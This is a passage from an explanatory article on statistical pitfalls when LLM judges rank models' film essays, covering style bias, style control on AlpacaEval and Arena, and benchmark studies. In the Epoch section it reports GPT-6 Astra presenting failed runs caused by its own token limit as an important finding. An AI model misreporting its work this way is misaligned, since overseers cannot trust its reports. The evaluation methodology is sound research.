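The formula assumes the assignments are independent, but four questions about *Citizen Kane* are less informative than one question about each of four films, because a model that knows *Citizen Kane* well may do well on all four. Suppose the 40 assignments consist of four questions on each of ten films, and results on the same film have a correlation of 0.3. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.9, so the 40 assignments give about as much information as 21 independent ones. The interval widens to 41–83%.

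When the assignments have a complicated structure, the bootstrap is easier to use than a formula. A computer repeatedly draws as many films as the test contains, at random and allowing repeats, and recalculates the result each time. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Akarajaradwong and colleagues did this with their 15 exam answers and found an alpha of 0.36 for the examiners, with a plausible range of −0.09 to 0.71.

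### Why asking again doesn't replace new assignments

Running the judge again takes much less work than preparing a new assignment, which may need a shot description written by someone who has watched the film. But a repeated run only shows how the judge scores the same essays, not how the models would do on a film outside the test.

Suppose one model's lead over another has a standard deviation of 0.8 points between assignments and 0.4 points between runs on the same assignment. With n assignments and r runs of each, the standard error of the average lead is

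√(0.8²/n + 0.4²/(n × r)).

More runs shrink only the second term.

| Plan | Scored comparisons | 95% margin on the average lead |
|---|---|---|
| 40 assignments, one run each | 40 | ±0.28 points |
| 40 assignments, ten runs each | 400 | ±0.25 points |
| 400 assignments, one run each | 400 | ±0.09 points |

Ten times as many runs hardly improve the estimate, while using ten times as many assignments cuts the margin of error by two-thirds. Repeated runs would help more with an erratic judge, so the evaluator should run a pilot to measure how much scores vary between runs and between assignments before deciding how many of each to use. The models also have to write new essays for new assignments, so the result depends less on whether one essay happened to turn out well.

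### Why repetition can't remove a preference for polish

Averaging scores across runs cancels errors that vary at random from one run to the next. It doesn't remove a preference for polished prose, however many runs there are, because that preference shifts the scores in the same direction every time.

Taking the majority vote of repeated runs can make a judge wrong more often. Suppose passage B is the better analysis, but a bias toward smooth prose leads the judge to choose passage A in 70% of runs. The majority of 11 independent runs will then favor A about 92% of the time.

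Sunkavalli found that one or two runs were enough to make each judge's scores stable, but averaging more runs didn't bring them closer to the human scores. On three of the four sets of US essays, the best judge's error was larger than the typical difference between two trained raters, even after averaging three runs.

Adding judges or assignments doesn't correct a bias that all the judges share. If a model wins 62% of the time only because its prose is smoother, its win rate without that advantage might be 50%. With 40 assignments, the interval around 62% runs from 47% to 77%, which includes 50%. With 360, it runs from 57% to 67%, and the evaluator wrongly concludes with confidence that the model is better. To find the error, the evaluator has to compare the judge's verdicts with those of experts who have checked the film, or separately test how the judge responds to style.

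## Comparing models when style affects the score

A judge's preference for polished prose can change the ranking of models unless they all write equally smoothly. The invented judge in the style test gave polished text 1.75 points more than plain text on average. Suppose one model's essays are 80% of the way from plain to polished and a rival's are 50%. If the bonus grows evenly with polish, the first model gains 0.3 × 1.75, or about 0.53 points, over the rival, which must then be better in substance by more than that to rank higher.

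An evaluator can't approve a judge once and use it for every comparison. A judge that ranks three similar models correctly may rank a fourth incorrectly if its developer trained it to score well with that kind of judge.

### Adding style to the ranking

Evaluators often turn pairwise verdicts into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every competitor one number for its strength. The larger the gap between two strengths, the more often the stronger competitor should win. Style control is a statistical adjustment that estimates how models would compare if their answers had the same measured style. It adds one term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

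P(i beats j) = σ(βi − βj + γΔs)

- P(i beats j) is the probability that the judge prefers model i's text to model j's.
- βi and βj are the strengths of the two models.
- Δs is the measured difference in style between the two texts, such as a difference in length. It is positive when model i's text has more of the feature.
- γ is how strongly that difference sways the judge. If γ is zero, the feature has no effect.
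- σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 50%.

The quantity inside the brackets is the log-odds of a win, ln(p/(1 − p)). A model that wins 62% of its comparisons has log-odds of ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49. Suppose its essays are 600 words long, its rival's are 400, and Δs is the difference in length divided by the total, or 200/1,000 = 0.2. If γ is 2, length contributes 2 × 0.2 = 0.40. That leaves 0.09 for the difference in strength, which gives an adjusted win rate of σ(0.09), or about 52%, so length accounts for most of the lead. Sampling error affects the 52% at least as much as the 62%, because γ is also an estimate.

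Estimating γ requires essays whose relative length varies. Suppose the first model wins 57% of comparisons when Δs is 0.1 and 67% when it is 0.3. Its log-odds of winning rise by 0.43, from 0.28 to 0.71, as Δs rises by 0.2, so γ is about 2. If the first model's essays were always 50% longer than the rival's, the formula would fit the results equally well whether the wins were attributed to length or to strength.

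The Bradley–Terry model also gives each competitor a single strength, so it cannot reproduce circular preferences. For example, a judge could prefer passage B to A for its detail, C to B for its prose, and A to C after noticing C's errors. Adding a style term does not remove this limitation.

### What adjustment did to two leaderboards

AlpacaEval is an automated benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled version, which fits a formula much like the one above and then predicts the win rate with the length difference set to zero.

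"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" tests its adjustment for answer length by asking the baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, to answer more briefly or in more detail than usual. The model's win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the adjustment and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. With the adjustment, a developer could therefore gain much less by asking for longer answers.

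The adjustment also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that the LLM judge overvalued length compared with people. But the Arena's voters also preferred long answers, so the closer match does not show that the adjusted ranking was free of length's influence.

AlpacaEval's standard judge and baseline both date from 2023. A leading model today would probably beat that baseline on nearly every question, so the benchmark is of little use for separating the best models, though the method remains more useful.

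LMSYS, the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced style control there in August 2024. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, describes how it works. They added four features to the Bradley–Terry formula: the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. For length, they divided the difference between the two answers by their combined length, because 20 extra tokens matter much more in a short answer. This gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20.

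GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On the hardest prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third. Length had much more influence than any formatting feature.

Both models that fell were small, and the ones that rose were larger. This would happen if the small models had learned to imitate the presentation of larger ones better than their substance. It would also happen if the small models' longer answers were more useful, in which case the adjustment took away credit they had earned. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their analysis uses votes on whatever answers the models gave, so it can't separate the effect of length from that of anything that tends to come with it.

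The leaderboard is still active, renamed LMArena and then, in early 2026, Arena. In *Text style control is out of sync*, the user andreferretti pointed out that the published style-control data lacked Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Arena had added in May 2026. The maintainers updated the data by hand. Other rankings have also adopted style control, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* has an appendix on its effect.

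Arena now uses the same technique to correct for biases other than style. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the votes showed two new biases. People favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. In May, Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley–Terry formula. An evaluator who shows essays in both orders can also add a position term, so that a judge's preference for the first essay doesn't count towards a model's strength.

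### A model tuned for the leaderboard

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it announced a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, which put the model in second place. That score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one Meta released for download. The experimental version gave long, chatty answers with many emoji. When the Arena tested the released version, it came 32nd. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters, and they published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons.

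The case shows why we can't assume that style effects cancel out when we rank models. They cancel only if the models write alike, and a developer who wants a high score has a reason to make its model write differently.

It also suggests how much style control can miss. The experimental version placed fifth with style control, only three places lower than without it, while the released version was 30 places lower. Adjusting for length, headings, bold phrases and lists evidently didn't remove most of what the tuning had added. Some of the difference may have been in substance, since nobody outside Meta knows everything that separated the two versions. But style control didn't adjust for enthusiasm or emoji, so a voter who liked them would still have raised the model's adjusted score.

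A high score for one version of a model may not predict how another version will perform, so people choosing a model to write film essays are better off testing the version they will use.

### Judges' favourites and other benchmarks

If style strongly affects judges' scores, judges may prefer models that don't do best on tests with known answers. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compared how eight leading models rank on four benchmarks. LiveBench and HELM have questions with correct answers. Chatbot Arena uses human votes, and Arena-Hard Auto uses an LLM judge.

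| Benchmarks compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard Auto and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard Auto | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard Auto | 0.40 |

The LLM judge's ranking was more similar to the voters' ranking than to the ranking from either test with correct answers. But a correlation based on eight models is very imprecise. By a standard approximation, the 0.40 could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9, and the 0.81 anywhere from about 0.2 to 1, so the pattern is suggestive but can't be established from the table alone.

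Feuer and colleagues then assembled a larger test, SOS-Bench, from 19 existing benchmarks with 152,380 test items. They report that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with SOS-Bench's measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following. However, many of the models they studied were versions of one small model, Llama 3 8B, with different further training. These versions learned most of their facts from the same source, so they may differ much more in how they write than in what they know. That would weaken the correlation with knowledge even for a good judge. Comparing models from several developers might give a different result.

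The researchers also altered the answers of one of these versions, which an LLM judge had ranked above GPT-4, and measured how far its Arena-Hard Auto score fell. In one set, they changed an important fact in each answer. For the other sets, they had GPT-4o mini rewrite the answers and instructed it to keep every factual claim.

| Change to the answers | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, with unusual words removed | 8% |
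| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Obnoxious and sarcastic in tone | 96% |

The judge's penalty for sarcasm is understandable, since most people would also reject an assistant that insulted them, and the sarcasm runs through the whole answer while the error affects one fact. Its penalty for compressed answers is more worrying. If GPT-4o mini followed its instructions, these answers made the same claims as the originals in fewer words, yet the judge penalised them almost five times as heavily as answers with an important error. A judge like this would be unlikely to reject passage C.

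In the same study, judges also scored each answer for style, correctness and other qualities. Across models, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style and 0.88 with correctness. This doesn't prove that style determined the result, because a stronger model usually writes better and makes fewer mistakes. The altered answers are better evidence, although the judge in that experiment, GPT-4o mini, is now old. Feuer's later work on schematic adherence, covered earlier, found that newer judges' overall verdicts still followed their own criteria only loosely.

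When the researchers replaced the benchmark's carefully chosen questions with questions from online forums such as AskHistorians, the ranking of models hardly changed. The better models may be better at everything, or the judge may be scoring a manner of writing that each model uses on every subject. If a test of film essays ranks models in the same order as a general chatbot test, the evaluator should check whether the scores depend on what the essays say about the films.

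### Continuing a film script

The most relevant recent comparison on film covers scripts rather than criticism. In *Comparative Study of Large Language Models on Chinese Film Script Continuation*, Cao, Yang and Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Qwen-Max the first half of 53 Chinese film scripts and asked them to write the second half. Each model made three attempts per film, and 144 pairs of attempts were usable. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-Reasoner, scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for similarity to the real second half. The researchers also calculated ROUGE-L, which measures overlap by the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts.

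| Measure (144 pairs) | GPT-5.2 | Qwen-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's overall score (of 100) | 44.79 | 25.72 |
| Word overlap with the real script (ROUGE-L) | 0.2114 | 0.2230 |
| Similarity of layout to the real script | 0.93 | 0.75 |

The judge strongly favoured GPT-5.2, but Qwen-Max scored slightly higher on word overlap. Word overlap is a poor measure of quality, because a model can write an excellent ending that shares few phrases with the original. Within each model's scripts, overlap had almost no correlation with the judge's score (0.08 for GPT-5.2 and 0.03 for Qwen-Max). The disagreement therefore doesn't show that the judge was wrong or that GPT-5.2's style raised its score, and no human readers scored the scripts to check.

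Some of GPT-5.2's lead may come from layout. Scripts have conventions for scene headings, dialogue and stage directions, and GPT-5.2 followed them more closely than Qwen-Max. In a continuation of *Farewell My Concubine* (1993), GPT-5.2 scored 0.991 for layout and Qwen-Max 0.427, and the judge gave them 72 and 25. Both models kept the layout of *Detective Chinatown* (2015) almost perfectly, and the judge's scores were much closer, at 32 and 25. Two examples are weak evidence, though, and Qwen-Max also changed the tone of *Farewell My Concubine*, which may have lowered its score.

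Layout is unlikely to explain the whole difference in scores. Over all the usable scripts, the judge gave GPT-5.2 an average of 29.76 for matching the real plot and Qwen-Max 13.18, a gap about as large as the one for format. A halo effect could have raised the plot scores, but a real difference in plotting is at least as likely. The instructions also told both models to follow the original layout, so the judge was partly rewarding them for doing as asked.

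The study measured how close each continuation came to an existing script and reported this as overall quality. It can't show how much of the gap between the models came from style, because their scripts differed in both style and content. Simple software could put both scripts in the same layout without changing the words, and judging them again would show how much of the gap came from format. This is even easier for film essays, which need no special layout.

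### Grading real work

The research group Epoch AI has compared models on work its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 round, in which six models each attempted 11 tasks once, including short research reports, graphics and experiment designs. The models had roughly the information a new employee would receive. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to a person's work.

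One failure resembles passage C. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A judge who saw only the write-up might have mistaken this for insight. The evaluator had to examine the experiment itself to find the mistake, just as the judge of a film essay has to look at the shot.

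In November, Hong tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on Epoch's work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None of the six met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Leading the benchmarks therefore didn't guarantee acceptable work. This result doesn't measure the effect of style, because the benchmarks and the work tasks call for different abilities, and a model that wrote well could still fall short in planning, judgment or attention to detail. Presentation is also a legitimate part of some tasks. In October, for example, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart where an Epoch designer made a clear one, and a grader who marked Fable's chart down was not showing bias.

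### When style is part of quality

A good objection to style control is that clarity and organisation are part of what makes an essay good. Passage B takes too long to reach its point, and would be better criticism if it put the boy's ignorance first. A reader who chooses the clearer essay isn't making a mistake that statistics should correct.

Longer answers can also be better. Li and colleagues give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which may make an answer both longer and better. In film analysis, an essay needs more words to describe more of a scene, such as where four people are in a room. If longer essays win for that reason, γ will be positive even for a perfect judge, and the adjustment will lower the score of the model that described the most.

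In the worked example, length contributed 0.40 to the log-odds of the model with the 62% win rate. If half of that contribution reflected useful detail, only 0.20 should be subtracted, leaving 0.29 and an adjusted win rate of 57%. If all of it did, the original 62% was right. The formula can't determine how much of the contribution reflected useful detail.

It is best to report both the unadjusted and the adjusted win rate. The unadjusted rate is the share of comparisons the model won with its essays as written. The adjusted rate estimates what that share would be if the essays matched on the measured features. A company that will publish the essays unedited should give more weight to the unadjusted rate, provided the judge's preferences match its readers', while a company whose editors will rewrite them has more reason to look at the adjusted rate. If the same model leads on both, it matters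 little which rate the company uses. If different models lead, somebody should read a sample of the essays that the wordier model won and check whether the extra words add anything of substance.

An experiment can also show how much of the length effect comes from merit. The evaluator adds filler to a randomly chosen half of a set of essays, and the same number of words of true, relevant description to the other half. If both additions raise the judge's scores equally, the length effect has little to do with quality. Li and colleagues planned randomised trials of length and formatting because editing the texts avoids the confounding that arises when analysing ordinary votes.

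The word limit and plain text recommended earlier keep Δs close to zero for length and formatting, so the adjusted and unadjusted rates will be almost the same. But a limit that suits the assignment is fairer than one chosen only to simplify the statistics. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can organise a 3,000-word essay, for example, shouldn't limit it to 80 words.

### What the usual style terms miss

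Standard style control would not correct a judge's preference for passage A over passage B. Neither passage has headings, bold phrases or lists, and they are nearly the same length, at 70 words for A and 80 for B. If a judge chose texts like A over texts like B 62% of the time, the adjustment would make A look slightly stronger, because it treats A's shorter length as a stylistic disadvantage. Using words instead of tokens, Δs for A is (70 − 80)/150 = −0.07. With γ = 2, the length difference lowers A's log-odds by 0.13, so removing its effect raises them from 0.49 to 0.62 and A's win rate from 62% to 65%.

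The formula can include other features. Li and colleagues mention that a model could extract them automatically, and *JudgeProfile* has used specificity, along with 86 other attributes, to predict judges' choices. An evaluator could therefore add the difference in the share of claims that are true and pass the substitution test. That share is 0% for A and C and 100% for B.

But this feature needs different treatment from length. If the evaluator adjusts for it, the new ranking estimates how the models would compare if their essays were equally specific and accurate. A model that writes like B would lose credit for its best quality. The feature's coefficient is still useful for testing the judge. If it is close to zero once length and formatting are in the formula, the judge isn't rewarding true, specific claims, and its ranking is a poor guide to how well the models analyze films.

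A separate count of such claims can change which model looks better. Here is an invented example with two models, X and Y:

| Measure | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 62% | 38% |
| Win rate adjusted for length and formatting | 52% | 48% |
| Claims that are film-specific and true | 30% | 75% |

Style control reduces X's clear lead to almost nothing, but it doesn't show that Y's essays are more informative about the films. Only the last row shows that, and someone has to check the essays' claims to produce it. Adjusting the judge's verdicts could not have supplied that information, nor could it have corrected the marks in the Polish exam, where the judge gave three failing drafts high scores.

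The evaluator should still check whether Y's claims support its readings, since a list of true details could score 100% in the last row. If they do, Y is the better choice for anyone who wants analysis, even though X wins more comparisons. Software for the other two rows is easy to find, including Arena-Rank, the open-source package behind Arena's leaderboard. The last row takes more work, but a sample may be enough, such as eight claims from each of 40 essays per model, or 640 claims in total.
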